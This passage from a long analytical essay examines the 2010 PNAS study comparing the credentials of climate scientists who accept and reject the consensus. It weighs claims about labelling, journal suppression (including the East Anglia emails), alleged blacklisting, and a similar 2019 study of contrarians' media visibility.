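PNAS continued to publish letters about the paper until the end of 2010. In September, *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?* (O'Neill and Boykoff, 2010) discussed what to call the people on the dissenting side. Lawrence Bodenstein's *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility* appeared in December.

They objected to the paper listing "climate denier" among its key terms because the phrase sounded moralistic and evoked Holocaust denial. They also distinguished sceptics from contrarians, whom they defined as critics with ideological motives or financial support from industry. They thought the paper used such words indiscriminately and that sorting everyone into two camps would polarise the debate further.

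Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, called this a semantic objection. They wrote that "denialism" was already an established concept in research, and that they had mentioned the disputed words only to place their paper in that literature. The paper's methods and results used only the terms "convinced" and "unconvinced". Separating sceptics from contrarians, they argued, would have required investigating each person's funding and motives and making the subjective judgments they were trying to avoid.

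The defence of "unconvinced" is persuasive, since the word is milder than the alternatives and makes no claim about motives. Choosing "climate denier" as a key term was harder to justify for authors who valued neutrality. *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, a 2015 review of research on such terms, later concluded that these labels, including academic ones, tend to shut people out of constructive discussion. The public had not agreed on what the labels meant either. The writer of Discover's *Who's a Skeptic/Denier/Dissenter/Contrarian?* had asked readers to help distinguish a sceptic from a denier, and got more than 500 comments but little agreement.

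In their reply, the authors also conceded that their unconvinced group might include sceptics, deniers and contrarians, and that their method could not tell them apart. They acknowledged too that few people would describe the earliest statements as attacks on a supposed consensus. An average for such a group covers people who rejected different things at different times, so it may not describe any of them well.

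### What survives without the IPCC authors

About 80 percent of the unconvinced scientists fell below the minimum of 20 climate publications, a result that does not depend on who was in the convinced group.

The finding about the top of the ranking is more vulnerable, because the 502 people included only through the IPCC could take places there. Without them, the unconvinced would have made up roughly 20 percent of the researchers with at least 20 climate publications, up from 10 percent. If signers were as common among the 97 convinced members of the top 100 as in the whole convinced group, about 43 would remain alongside the three unconvinced, whose share would be 6 or 7 percent. That share would be 11 percent if only a quarter of the 97 had signed, and would reach 20 percent only if no more than about a dozen had. These are rough estimates, but on any likely assumption the unconvinced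 are still scarcer among the most-published researchers than in the sample as a whole, though less scarce than the 97 percent figure suggests.

The averages are the weakest part of the study. The ratio of 119 to 60 compares a group of mostly IPCC authors with a group of mostly petition signers, so it doesn't measure how much more a typical scientist who accepts the finding has published than a typical scientist who rejects it.

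## Was dissenting work kept out of the journals?

Some critics distrusted the publication and citation records themselves, so even perfectly matched groups would not have satisfied them. In a field where nearly everyone accepts the consensus, the people who edit journals, review papers and advise on grants mostly accept it too. If they reject sound work because of its conclusions, dissenters will publish less and be cited less, whatever their ability. Their thin records would then be a result of the consensus, and using those records to support it would be circular.

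In *A new low for science and the NAS*, a critic at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the 2010 study that advocates of the mainstream view had received billions in research money and had shut sceptics out of key journals, so it was "no wonder there is a discrepancy".

Dissenting work could be kept out of journals without a conspiracy, because reviewers may honestly think a dissenting paper is wrong and look harder for its faults. *Are Cops on the Science Beat?* is a 2017 set of letters in *Issues in Science and Technology* about the alleged policing of climate research. One correspondent recalled a 1980 finding by Alan Manne and Richard Richels that engineers' political views on nuclear energy strongly influenced their judgments on seemingly unrelated factual questions. Another, a postdoctoral researcher at Utrecht, worried about papers that young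 academics never submit because they fear hostile reviews or a damaged reputation. A journal's rejection records would not include those papers.

### The East Anglia emails

The critics' main evidence was about 1,000 emails taken from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group that helps to compile a record of global temperatures. Phil Jones, the CRU's director, wrote the most notorious of them in July 2004 to Michael Mann, an American climatologist. Jones and Kevin Trenberth were then leading a chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report. Jones told Mann that he couldn't see two papers being in the report, and that he and Trenberth would "keep them out somehow", if necessary by changing the definition of peer-reviewed work.

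One of the two papers was by the economist Ross McKitrick and the climatologist Patrick Michaels of the Cato Institute. They argued that economic development around weather stations accounted for much of the measured warming on land, and that correcting for it would cut the trend from 0.27°C per decade to 0.11°C or less. The chapter's first two drafts did not mention their paper. The final version cited it and gave reasons for rejecting its conclusion.

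Jones later told MPs that he had only been saying he didn't think the papers were very good, but Pearce (2010), in the Guardian article *Climate change emails between scientists reveal flaws in peer review*, thought the email meant what it appeared to mean. Trenberth told Pearce that he had played no part in the plan and that both papers had been cited. However, the email is poor evidence about the publication counts, because McKitrick and Michaels had already published their paper and Google Scholar could list it whatever the IPCC did.

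A dispute at the journal *Climate Research* bears more directly on the study's measures. In 2003 the journal published a review by the astrophysicists Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who surveyed 240 earlier studies and concluded that the 20th century was not the warmest of the past thousand years. Mann suggested encouraging colleagues to stop submitting papers to the journal and citing papers in it. Such a boycott would lower the citation totals of researchers who published there, even if no journal rejected their manuscripts.

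Writers at RealClimate replied that a suggestion among colleagues was not pressure. But Mann had also written of considering what to "tell or request" of colleagues on the journal's editorial board. The paper's poor quality is a better defence. The journal's chief editor, Hans von Storch, who was on poor terms with campaigners on both sides, resigned along with several other editors. He said that no outsider had pressed him to go and that he left because of "insufficient quality control on a bad paper". The publisher admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions.

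In January 2005 Mann complained that "contrarians" had found a way into *Geophysical Research Letters*, which was publishing a critique of his work by McKitrick and Stephen McIntyre, a sceptical blogger. Tom Wigley, another climatologist, suggested that if they could find documentary evidence that the editor, James Saiers, was "in the greenhouse skeptics camp", they could try to have him removed. The journal still published the critique. Saiers left a year after the exchange, when his three-year term ended, and told Pearce that the emailers had nothing to do with it. Of all these exchanges, Wigley's message best fits the suppression argument, because he proposed acting against an editor for his opinions.

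Papers that never appeared are harder to trace. In March 2004 Jones told Mann that he had recently rejected two papers by people who thought CRU was wrong about Siberia, and that he "went to town in both reviews". Pearce identified one as probably by Lars Kamel, a Swedish astrophysicist who had found much less warming around Lake Baikal than Jones had. Kamel blamed the difference on urban warming but gave no data or analysis to support this. Pearce thought the paper deserved consideration as a rare attempt to replicate Jones's results, while the RealClimate writers thought any competent reviewer would have rejected it. Kamel had not kept the reviews, and he left academic science without submitting the paper elsewhere.

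Jones was judging a criticism of his own work, which Pearce considered a conflict of interest. The RealClimate writers pointed out that editors often consult the scientist under criticism, because that person can tell quickly whether the criticism has substance. This practice is reasonable if the editor weighs that scientist's review against others, but it protects a dissenter less well when the editor shares the reviewer's opinion.

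### What the inquiries concluded

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported first, in March 2010. Its report, *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit*, found no sign that Jones had tried to subvert peer review and said that academics should be free to comment informally on papers. The committee left a detailed examination to a review that the university had commissioned from Sir Muir Russell.

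*The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) examined three disputes about journals and found no subversion of peer review in any of them. In one of these, the *Climate Research* affair, Russell and colleagues considered the strong reaction understandable. They stated that none of the four reviewers of the Soon and Baliunas paper had recommended rejection, whereas Pearce had reported that all four had.

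Another case looked worse in a single email than in the full correspondence. Keith Briffa, a CRU scientist who edited the journal *Holocene*, had asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper. The other messages, which Briffa gave to Russell's team, showed that one reviewer had already advised rejection and that Briffa was chasing a second review that was almost a year late. When the second review was milder than the first, he invited the authors to revise and offered to speed up publication.

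The third case concerned Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen, editor of *Energy and Environment*, a journal open to sceptics. She accused Jones of pressuring her university department. He had complained to her head of department after she circulated an email alleging possible "serious scientific fraud" by CRU. The head defended her freedom to be critical, and Jones dropped the matter.

Russell and colleagues found no improper exclusion of the McKitrick and Michaels paper, noting that a whole team was responsible for the IPCC chapter. They said the team might have rejected the paper "too easily" because it conflicted so strongly with the general view, but called this speculation.

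Montford attacked these findings in *The Climategate Inquiries* (2010), a report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a sceptical think tank. He complained that Russell's team had interviewed none of CRU's critics and ignored the affair at *Geophysical Research Letters*. One team member, Geoffrey Boulton, had worked at the university for 18 years. The team did consider written evidence from McKitrick, McIntyre and Boehmer-Christiansen, but the omission of *Geophysical Research Letters* was a serious gap.

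The inquiry was also too narrow to settle the suppression argument. Russell and colleagues asked whether particular scientists had behaved improperly, and relied on advice from the editor of *The Lancet* that fierce arguments over papers are normal in contested fields. But normal behaviour can still disadvantage a minority. If most reviewers are a little harsher on conclusions they dislike, dissenters will have more papers rejected even if no reviewer commits misconduct.

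### How much would suppression have to explain?

The emails came from one research unit, so they cannot reveal how often dissenters met rejection elsewhere. The size of the gap gives some idea of how much suppression there would have to be. For the 93 unconvinced researchers in the main comparison to average 119 climate publications, like the convinced, instead of 60, they would have needed this many more works between them:

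(119 − 60) × 93 = 5,487

Individual rejections like those in the emails could hardly account for the gap in publication counts. The counts included unreviewed pieces, so a researcher rejected by the main journals could still add to the total. The suppression argument is more plausible if disadvantages accumulate, with a rejected paper leading to a lost grant and the lost grant to several fewer papers later. But this could not explain why a particle physicist or an economist who signed a petition had never worked on climate.

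In their August reply, Anderegg and colleagues said that suppression was not a tenable explanation because climate research appeared in such a wide range of journals, including some open to dissent that Google Scholar covered. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts sceptical arguments, reports a count by John Mashey of 21 papers that a group of 15 dissenters published in *Climate Research*. One sympathetic editor, Chris de Freitas, accepted 14 of them. Mashey's count weakens the claim that dissenters had nowhere to publish, but it also suggests that their chances depended on which editor handled the paper, which is part of what the critics allege. Publishing in a minor journal also raises a researcher's publication count more than their citations, since fewer researchers may read the paper.

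Anderegg also pointed to scientists' incentives. He said in Mongabay's *Scientific expertise lacking among 'doubters' of climate change* that a young researcher who could overturn the mainstream view would become "absolutely famous", and that "everyone wants to be the next Darwin". The prospect of fame is a good reason for a scientist with decisive evidence to persist, but a weaker one for someone with a modest dissenting result, who must still get it past reviewers.

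Schneider put the burden of proof on the critics. In Scientific American's *Experto Crede*, he called their charge "a data-free assertion of conspiracy" and said they had no figures on rejection rates or on the quality of the reviews they received. That was a fair complaint about people who asserted suppression as a fact. But journals keep their rejections confidential, so critics could not easily have obtained such figures. Schneider, who had edited *Climatic Change* since the 1970s, was better placed to get them.

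### Comparing credentials instead of publications

Anderegg tried to avoid this problem in a separate 2010 article in *Climatic Change*, *Moving Beyond Scientific Agreement*, by comparing credentials that journal editors do not control. If dissenters had the same training and specialties as other climate scientists but far fewer publications, suppression might be the reason. Different backgrounds would be a more ordinary explanation.

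He looked up the doctorates and research fields of a sample of the unconvinced group. Thirty percent either had no documented PhD or had one outside the natural sciences. He estimated the figure at 5 percent for his comparison sample, which came from a survey of US climate scientists by Rosenberg and colleagues. Nearly half of the dissenters with natural science PhDs specialised in geology.

This is good evidence that many dissenters had few climate publications because they were not climate scientists. It also helps explain why so few reached the study's publication minimum.

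The comparison sample is a problem, though. Rosenberg and colleagues surveyed people who had published in peer-reviewed journals that covered climate research, so their sample was less likely to include anyone those journals had shut out. Anderegg again compared petition signers with people selected for their research, but signers of the supporting statements would have been a fairer match. Identifying someone's research field may also depend on what they have managed to publish.

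A difference in background does not rule out unfair treatment either. McKitrick was an economist, but an editor could not judge from that whether his statistics were right. More importantly, the averages for the whole sample do not separate out the dissenters who were climate specialists. About 30 of every 100 people in the sample lacked a natural-science doctorate, and nearly 35 more were geologists. The suppression argument is strongest for the specialists among the remaining 35 or so, and Anderegg's figures do not show whether they published less than equally qualified colleagues who accepted the consensus.

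Some dissenting specialists, such as Michaels and John Christy, evidently did well, so dissent did not bar a scientist from publishing, but their careers don't indicate how many others gave up.

### What evidence would settle it?

In *The AJES Response to May & Crok*, May (2024) described a recent case of alleged suppression. He and Marcel Crok had written an invited paper for the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*, and it had passed peer review and appeared online. According to May, the publisher, Wiley, then objected and "forced" the journal's board to intervene. This is one party's account of one paper. A correspondent in *Issues in Science and Technology* observed that such stories cannot show whether they are exceptions or the rule, and that in politically charged fields one person's quality control can look like censorship to another.

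Journals could help by releasing anonymised records of submissions, reviews and decisions, which researchers could match to authors' public positions. Funding agencies could do the same for grant applications. A lower acceptance rate for dissenters would not prove bias, because their papers might be worse, so independent specialists would have to grade the manuscripts without knowing the authors or the decisions. A cleaner test would be to send reviewers papers with identical methods but opposite conclusions and compare their recommendations. Neither approach would capture work that people were afraid to submit, so a survey of researchers who had left the field would also be useful.

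Other researchers have looked for bias in the published results. Journals in many fields favour striking findings, and when weak ones go unpublished, the small studies that do appear tend to report unusually large effects. Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2017), in *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*, looked for such distortions in articles containing 1,154 experimental results. They found no evidence that non-significant results were missing, but authors did report larger effects in their abstracts than in the body of their articles, especially in high-impact journals. The Cato Institute cited the paper as a reason to re-examine the US government's climate assessments.

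Reckova and Irsova did find a bias in published estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. Large estimates were more likely to be published, and after correcting for this they thought most of the literature was consistent with warming of 1.4 to 2.3°C. That lends some support to critics who say low estimates are harder to publish, though authors may have chosen not to submit low results. Even the corrected range is compatible with humans having caused most of the recent warming. Both studies tested for bias by the size or statistical strength of a result, so neither can show whether a dissenter's paper had a worse chance of publication than an equally good one by a scientist who accepted the consensus.

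## Was the list a blacklist?

Some critics thought the study would help to shut dissenters out. A blacklist is usually a list of people whom employers or others have agreed to exclude, as Hollywood studios excluded suspected communists starting in 1947. The 2010 paper was not a blacklist in that sense, because it named nobody and did not recommend denying the unconvinced jobs, grants or places in journals. Prall's website came closer, because it listed dissenters by name and repeated labels that other people had given them. How well the word fits depends on what was public, who chose the labels, whether the authors recommended excluding anyone, and whether anyone suffered as a result.

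### What readers could see

The paper's supplement described the statements used to form the two groups and linked to Prall's *Links to source documents*, where readers could find them. In their August reply, Anderegg and colleagues called this a compromise. They had refused journalists' requests for names before publication, but they also expected pressure to release their raw data. They found it ironic that people who had accused climate scientists of hiding data were now complaining about a list of names.

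The linked page was part of Prall's website, and one more click led to his tables, which he had been compiling since November 2008. *Skeptical Authors on Climate Science* lists each dissenter's name, employer, field, number of climate works and citations, with a short tag for each statement the person had signed. Another page showed photographs of more than 1,300 climate authors and sceptics. Prall put red brackets around the self-declared sceptics, and in *Most-Cited Authors on Climate Science* he described his page of photographs as "mostly for fun". He treated mainstream scientists in much the same way, listing them in tables and posting photographs of most of the IPCC contributors.

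Anderegg and colleagues insisted that "the broader website is not the paper data". The website did cover far more people, including many who had signed nothing, and its publication counts changed over time. But Prall, one of the paper's authors, noted next to his tags which statements the study had used. Although the authors had not published their list of names, a reader could therefore work out almost everyone in both the unconvinced and convinced groups.

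A reader of RealClimate pointed out that the signers had willingly signed these petitions, and that anyone could make a blacklist from the originals. The originals do provide the names, but they don't rank the signers by citations or collect their photographs on one page.

Many readers confused the website with the study. Behind the Black's *Climate Change and the Black List*, a blog post from June 2010, said that Prall had published "the full list of skeptical scientists". Kenneth Green of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, had signed two of the dissenting statements and knew he was in the sample. He complained that the study had undercounted his publications. The authors had released no figures for individuals, so he had presumably looked himself up on Prall's site.

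### Who called it a blacklist?

On the day the paper appeared, Pielke, the political scientist whose father came first in Prall's table of dissenters, posted that he would call the unconvinced group "the 'black list'". Roy Spencer, a climate scientist who had signed several of the statements, wrote in *The Global Warming Inquisition Has Begun* (Spencer, 2010) that the study lent "a pseudo-scientific air of respectability" to a blacklist of the scientists who rejected the mainstream view.

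Green (2010), in *The National Academy of Blacklists*, accused the academy of taking Joseph McCarthy, the senator who hunted alleged communists in the 1950s, as its role model. He thought the paper was meant to delegitimise anyone who disagreed with a vague consensus. Mainstream scientists had made the same comparison in May 2010, when 255 members of the academy signed a letter condemning "McCarthy-like threats of prosecution" against climate researchers.

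Thomas Fuller, a writer for the news site Examiner, was more worried about scientists who had not yet spoken. In an open letter to Schneider, he asked about "establishing a climate of fear" that would discourage scientists from giving their true opinion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted the letter in its attack on the paper.

Most of these critics had a stake in the argument, as signers, relatives of signers or opponents of climate policy. Eric Steig, who accepted the mainstream view and wrote for RealClimate, had no such stake, but he told Pielke that he was "totally appalled". A reader commenting under Schmidt and Steig's post also quoted him as writing on Dot Earth, a New York Times blog, that listing the people analysed was disturbing and that "the 'blacklist' metaphor is appropriate". He added that others could now use the list to blacklist "believers" too.

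The reader who quoted Steig objected that the paper contained no such list and suggested that Steig had not read it. The paper did not contain such a list, so Steig's objection makes more sense as a complaint about Prall's tables, which listed both sides.

Three days after the paper appeared, Schmidt and Steig published a joint position that was milder than Steig's comments. They thought it "completely legitimate" to examine the credentials of anyone who makes public statements, especially someone who claims scientific expertise. They compared this to checking whether medical advice comes from a quack or the Surgeon General, and broadly supported Prall's database for that reason. They also denied that listing signers delegitimised the signers' views, since scientists usually lose credibility because of what they have said. But they held that using political opinions rather than scientific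 merit to affect funding or hiring, start investigations or harass scientists "has no place in a free society". Steig still felt more strongly than Schmidt that some of Prall's classifications had gone too far.

Their distinction is useful, but it concerns how people use information, and whoever publishes a table of names has little control over that. An editor can use the table to check whether a petition signer has ever worked on climate, and a head of department can use the same entry to find out which side an applicant is on.

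### Could people be listed without signing anything?

Pielke claimed that being named on Senator Inhofe's list of sceptics was enough to put a scientist on the blacklist. He was wrong about the study, but the website had given him some reason to make the claim.

Prall used separate columns for what people had signed and what others had said about them. He used the second to mark anyone named by Marc Morano, the Inhofe aide who compiled the senator's list, or profiled in Lawrence Solomon's book *The Deniers*. He explained in his key that some of these people had signed no sceptical declaration and were there only because someone else had called them sceptics. He also warned readers to take the Inhofe list "with a grain of salt", because it included supporters of emission cuts. Pielke quoted this warning in his post. Prall also noted that several of the people in Solomon's book were not sceptics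 "by any stretch" and that two of them, Sami Solanki and Nigel Weiss, had complained about how Solomon portrayed them.

So Prall was often correcting other people's labels. He was also giving those labels a wider audience, and a visitor skimming for a name might not have read the key.

In Climate Audit's *Stephen Schneider* (2010), the sceptical blogger Stephen McIntyre recalled complaining to Schneider that the public list named him as a signer of various petitions, although he had signed none of them. By McIntyre's account, Schneider replied that the PNAS paper used a different list, which did not include him. McIntyre objected that Schneider answered "as though that resolved the matter". The reply settled the complaint about the study but not the one about the website. Prall later added a note to his table of dissenters saying that McIntyre had signed none of the statements and was not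 in the study's dataset.

The table was not limited to people who had signed sceptical statements, although Prall introduced it that way. David Henderson, an economist with 26 climate works, is listed only as a member of the New Zealand Climate Science Coalition, a sceptical group whose membership list the study did not use.

Pielke's point is partly right, but for a reason he did not give: the study used the interviewees from *The Great Global Warming Swindle*. Four people in Prall's table have at least 20 climate works and only the film's tag: John Christy; the astrophysicist Nir Shaviv; the biogeographer Philip Stott; and Nigel Calder, a former editor of *New Scientist*. If the study's counts were the same, all four were in the main comparison without having signed a statement. They would make up about 4 percent of the 93 unconvinced researchers, too few to change the results much. Still,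 people have less control over the message when they agree to an interview than when they sign a letter. Eigil Friis-Christensen, a Danish space scientist, is also in the table of dissenters because of the film. His tag is in parentheses, which according to Prall's *TGGWS authors table* marks interviewees who objected to how the film presented their views.

Scientists on the mainstream side also had grounds for complaint. Prall's key to the mainstream statements listed RealClimate, which he described as an "activist" website by ten climate scientists. Schmidt and Steig protested that contributing to it "is not a statement about policy preferences", and warned that classifying people by anything other than positions they had declared themselves risked guilt by association. The study did not use the RealClimate tag, and a later version of the key replaced "activist" with "affirmative".

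Anderegg and colleagues were most indignant about comparisons with Morano's list, which they called irresponsible because he had chosen names by his own "reading and misreading" of scientists' work. They had relied almost entirely on documents that people had chosen to sign. That difference answers most of the complaint about labels as far as the study is concerned, but signers could still dispute what their signatures meant. Green, for example, accepted the basic theory of the greenhouse effect but doubted climate models and most climate policies. He objected that the Cato advertisement he had signed said almost nothing about the IPCC's finding.

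### Did the authors recommend excluding anyone?

Near the end of the paper, the authors argued that credibility should help determine the "relative weight of and attention to these groups of researchers" when journalists, policymakers and the public discuss climate change. The Competitive Enterprise Institute took this sentence as a sign that the study's real purpose was to deny sceptics a platform.

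The sentence does not mention jobs, grants or journals, and giving someone less attention is different from giving them none. Schneider did not object to reporters quoting dissenters. Journalists have to choose whom to interview, and relevant expertise is a better basis for that choice than having one guest from each side.

The weak point in the advice is the word "groups", because an editor who followed it literally would give a dissenter less attention for belonging to the unconvinced group, whatever that person had published. Since the two groups' publication records overlap, the editor would sometimes discount the more experienced researcher. The editor could avoid this by looking up each person's own record, which requires no list of dissenters. Patients choose doctors by their training and specialty, not by which open letters they have signed, so the authors' oncologist analogy also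 supports this approach.

Researchers later measured how much media attention each side received. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (2019), for example, started from a list of 386 "contrarians".

### Did anyone's career suffer?

Behind the Black predicted that opponents would use the list as a "sledge hammer" to destroy reputations and careers. Fuller commented on RealClimate, "It will be used as a blacklist," and Schmidt replied, "Oh please."

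Harm of this kind is hard to document, because a university rarely explains why it rejects an applicant, and an editor who doesn't call a scientist leaves no record. Many of the unconvinced were retired or near the end of their careers, so they had fewer appointments to lose than a postdoctoral researcher. If the study or the website did discourage people, they were most likely younger scientists deciding whether to sign the next letter, and they would not appear on any list.

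Several dissenters have described professional harm, but the best-known cases cannot be traced to the study. In one case, Andrew Freedman, the science editor of the news site Mashable, told Pielke during a 2016 argument on Twitter that he was "on many reporters' 'do not call' lists despite your expertise", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet. Pielke had been demanding a correction to an article that quoted him, and he called the lists a media blacklist related to his climate work. If Freedman was right, reporters were excluding someone they considered an expert. That is closer to blacklisting than anything in the 2010 paper, and it goes against the paper's advice to give more attention to people with more expertise.

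Lennart Bengtsson, a Swedish meteorologist, joined the Global Warming Policy Foundation in 2014 and left within weeks. In his resignation letter, quoted in Climate Etc.'s *The scourge of prosocial censorship* (2025), he said that colleagues were withdrawing their support and their names from joint papers, and that if this continued he would be unable to work normally and would even start to worry about his health and safety. He said it reminded him of the time of McCarthy, a comparison Schmidt dismissed as "ridiculous". Scientists are free to choose their co-authors, and no one needed a list to know that Bengtsson had joined a sceptical organisation. If his account is accurate, though, he suffered professionally because of an affiliation, regardless of the merit of his research. Informal pressure like this can have the same effect as a blacklist and is much harder to trace.

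### Judith Curry and the word "unhirable"

The American climatologist Judith Curry, who runs Climate Etc., accepts that carbon dioxide warms the planet but thinks her colleagues understate the uncertainties. An article quoted in Behind the Black's *The blackballing of Judith Curry* claimed that her independence had "cost her dear". It said the hostility began with the East Anglia emails of 2009, when she started calling for scientists to be more accountable. By that account, her troubles began before the PNAS paper appeared.

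In February 2020, another public list led to a dispute about Curry. Skeptical Science's database "Misinformation by Source" collects statements by named people and links each one to a rebuttal. Pielke accused the site of openly admitting that it used the database to destroy Curry's career and make her "unhirable". Dana Nuccitelli, who writes for the site, responded there in *On climate misinformation and accountability*. He said he had only observed that Curry's habit of spreading climate myths, which her page in the database documented, would make it difficult for a university to hire her. He argued that the problem was her own words and that a website run by volunteers had no power over academic appointments.

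Pielke's version was unfair, since predicting that universities will hesitate to hire someone is different from trying to prevent the hire. But Nuccitelli didn't treat the database as a neutral record either. He described complaints about it as attempts to avoid "accountability and consequences", and listed statements that would probably make a university hesitate. One was Curry's claim that there was "no scientific basis for saying that warming hasn't stopped". A hiring committee can fairly ask a climatologist to defend that claim, because it concerns evidence in her own field. Nuccitelli also listed disputing the expert consensus on human-caused warming, which is a much weaker reason to hesitate. A committee that counted disagreement with the consensus against an applicant, without asking how good her reasons were, would help produce the agreement that studies like the one in 2010 were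 meant to measure.

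## What happened when a similar comparison was published in 2019?

On 13 August 2019, *Nature Communications* published *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, by Alexander Petersen and LeRoy Westerling of the University of California, Merced, and Emmanuel Vincent, who had worked there earlier. The paper compared 386 "contrarians" with 386 highly cited climate researchers. Judith Curry was listed among the "contrarians", six months before the argument over whether Skeptical Science had made her "unhirable". The paper cited the 2010 study and also measured how often each person appeared in the news, which the earlier study had not done.

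The 2019 study had a more extreme version of the 2010 paper's selection problem and came much closer to being a blacklist.

### Two lists of 386

The 2019 paper drew its list of contrarians from three public sources. It took 226 names from the speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate policy, and from the lead authors listed in a 2015 report that sceptics had written with Heartland's help as a rival to the IPCC's. The other 160 names came from DeSmog, a campaigning website that profiles people it accuses of spreading climate disinformation. The report's lead authors had put their names to a document, but speaking at a conference did not mean endorsing anything, and people do not choose whether DeSmog profiles them.

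The 2019 study drew its group of scientists from about 200,000 papers on climate change found in the Web of Science, an index of academic journals. It added up the citations to each researcher's papers and selected the 386 people with the highest totals. It did not check what they thought about the causes of warming.

They then counted news coverage with Media Cloud, an open database of articles and blog posts. *Juxtaposition of climate change contrarians and scientists in the media* (2019), the study's data archive, describes searching for each person's full name plus the word "climate". The articles dated from January 2000 to October 2016. They also counted coverage separately in 30 mainstream outlets, including the Guardian, Reuters and Fox News.

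Only 224 of the 386 contrarians had any climate papers in the index, so some comparisons covered only those 224 and the 224 most-cited scientists.

| Measure | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Climate papers (224 in each group) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations to those papers (224 in each group) | 130,833 | 992,206 |
| Media articles, all sources (386 in each group) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (386 in each group) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
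| Media articles, all sources (224 in each group) | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (224 in each group) | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The scientists had 3.8 times as many papers and 7.6 times as many citations. The contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles overall and in about the same number in the mainstream outlets. Among published researchers, the scientists were 38 percent ahead in those outlets. (The authors described the gap between the two groups of 224 across all sources as 1 percent, but their own counts make it about 5 percent.)

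### A citation gap that had to appear

The researchers chose one group because its members had the most citations, and then reported that it had more citations than the other group. If they had compared the 224 most-cited climate scientists with 224 climate scientists who play the piano, the pianists would also have had far fewer citations, simply because of how the groups were chosen.

The 2019 study chose its group of scientists by their citations, so it could not include a check like the 2010 study's rerun with signers only. It did try a less-cited comparison group, the 162 scientists ranked below the top 224, but they were still among the 386 most cited of roughly 50,000 researchers.

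In January 2020 the journal printed a clarification. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) wrote in *Addendum* that they had not been trying to show that scientists had more authority in science, or that contrarians had more media coverage, since either "would be tautological given our group selection criteria". The concession about media coverage matters as much as the one about citations, because DeSmog profiles people who are active in public debate, while a citation ranking includes many researchers who have had no contact with reporters. The median contrarian appeared in 22.5 articles and the median scientist in five.

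They said their finding came from looking at the two differences together. That doesn't make the group totals better evidence, because a gap created by how the groups were selected remains when it is considered alongside another. Their better evidence is that contrarians tended to get more coverage than scientists with similar publication records. However, few people in the two groups had similar records, and the contrarians who did were still on the list partly because they were outspoken.

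Westerling made a stronger claim about the contrarians in the university's press release, UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* (2019). He said that most were not scientists and that the rest had "very thin credentials" and "aren't even in the league of the average career climate scientist". The study had compared them only with the elite, but one of its side results bears on the average. The 224 published contrarians made up about 0.44 percent of the researchers in the citation analysis and received 1.1 percent of the citations from everyone outside the two groups. That is about two and a half times an even share:

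1.1 / 0.44 = 2.5

This is a crude average. A few heavily cited people raise it, and so do papers that the name-matching credited to the wrong person. The authors thought these errors had inflated the contrarians' totals more than the scientists'. Many of the 50,000 researchers had probably written only a paper or two and were not career climate scientists. Even so, the figure does not support what Westerling said.

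### What the counts show about the news

The coverage led with the 49 percent figure. *Climate deniers get more media play than scientists* (Hood, 2019), a report for the news agency AFP, opened with it and then explained that the doubters included business people and politicians.

Contrarians without a climate paper account for most of the contrarians' surplus of 8,542 articles. Subtracting the published contrarians' articles from the total for all contrarians leaves 9,402 that named only people without a climate paper. The same subtraction for the scientists leaves 1,634 that named only the lower-ranked 162. The difference is 7,768 articles, or about nine-tenths of the surplus. Nearly all of the surplus also came from outside the 30 mainstream outlets. Within those outlets, the two groups were only 19 articles apart.

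A few famous names added a lot to the contrarians' media count. *The following article was sent to me by CFact* (2019), a blogger's copy of a mailing from CFact, a group that opposes climate policy, credits Marc Morano with 4,171 media references, Senator James Inhofe with 2,628 and Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas, with 1,903. If those numbers match the study's data, the three men accounted for more than a fifth of the contrarians' individual appearances. Morano, who had once compiled Inhofe's list of sceptics, now worked for CFact and ran Climate Depot, the website that published the most articles naming contrarians, so the study counted some of a contrarian's own output as media attention.

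The last row of the table is the most useful comparison because it leaves out the politicians and most of the blogs. The scientists were ahead in it. The published contrarians still appeared in 1,619 articles, which is a lot for people who, according to surveys, represent a few percent of scientific opinion. But that number is hard to interpret because the two groups were the same size, even though there are few prominent contrarians and thousands of climate scientists. Reporters looking for a dissenter call the same people repeatedly, while their calls to mainstream scientists are spread over many people the study did not search for. Katharine Hayhoe, for example, a climate scientist who appears constantly in the American media, was not among the 386. The press release was therefore wrong to report that "about half the mainstream media visibility" went to deniers, who had only half of the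 mentions of people on the two lists.

The main counts also treated an article that ridiculed someone the same as one that quoted him as an authority. In a closer analysis of 2,256 articles from six news organisations, reporters more often quoted the scientists on scientific points, while contrarians were more likely to get a passing mention or a quotation with no science in it. Only about 7 percent of the articles, and 12 percent of those in the *Wall Street Journal*, named people from both lists. This fits poorly with the press release, which was about "false balance", the pairing of scientists with sceptics that Prall had complained about. The true share is probably higher, as the authors noted, because a reporter could have paired a listed person with someone on neither list.

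The selection cannot easily explain where the coverage appeared. About 14 percent of the scientists' articles came from the 30 mainstream outlets, compared with under 10 percent of the contrarians'. Contrarians depended more on blogs and smaller sites, and the paper's data supported this part of its argument best. But the data were already becoming dated. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, by 2019 newspapers in five English-speaking countries, except for some right-leaning titles, were giving much less space to people who denied the science.

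### Politicians, Scott Denning and eight people on both lists

Curry, in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'*, called the 2019 paper "the worst paper I have ever seen published in a reputable journal". She was on the list and so had a personal stake, but several of her objections were sound. She thought it was a category error to compare a group of scientists, journalists and politicians with a group made up entirely of scientists. The Competitive Enterprise Institute made the same complaint in *Climate Study Urges Blacklisting of Contrarians* and asked where the celebrities on the other side were, such as Senator Bernie Sanders and the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. A fair test would have compared politicians with politicians. The critics expected such a test to show that supporters of climate action get far more coverage, though they had not counted the coverage themselves.

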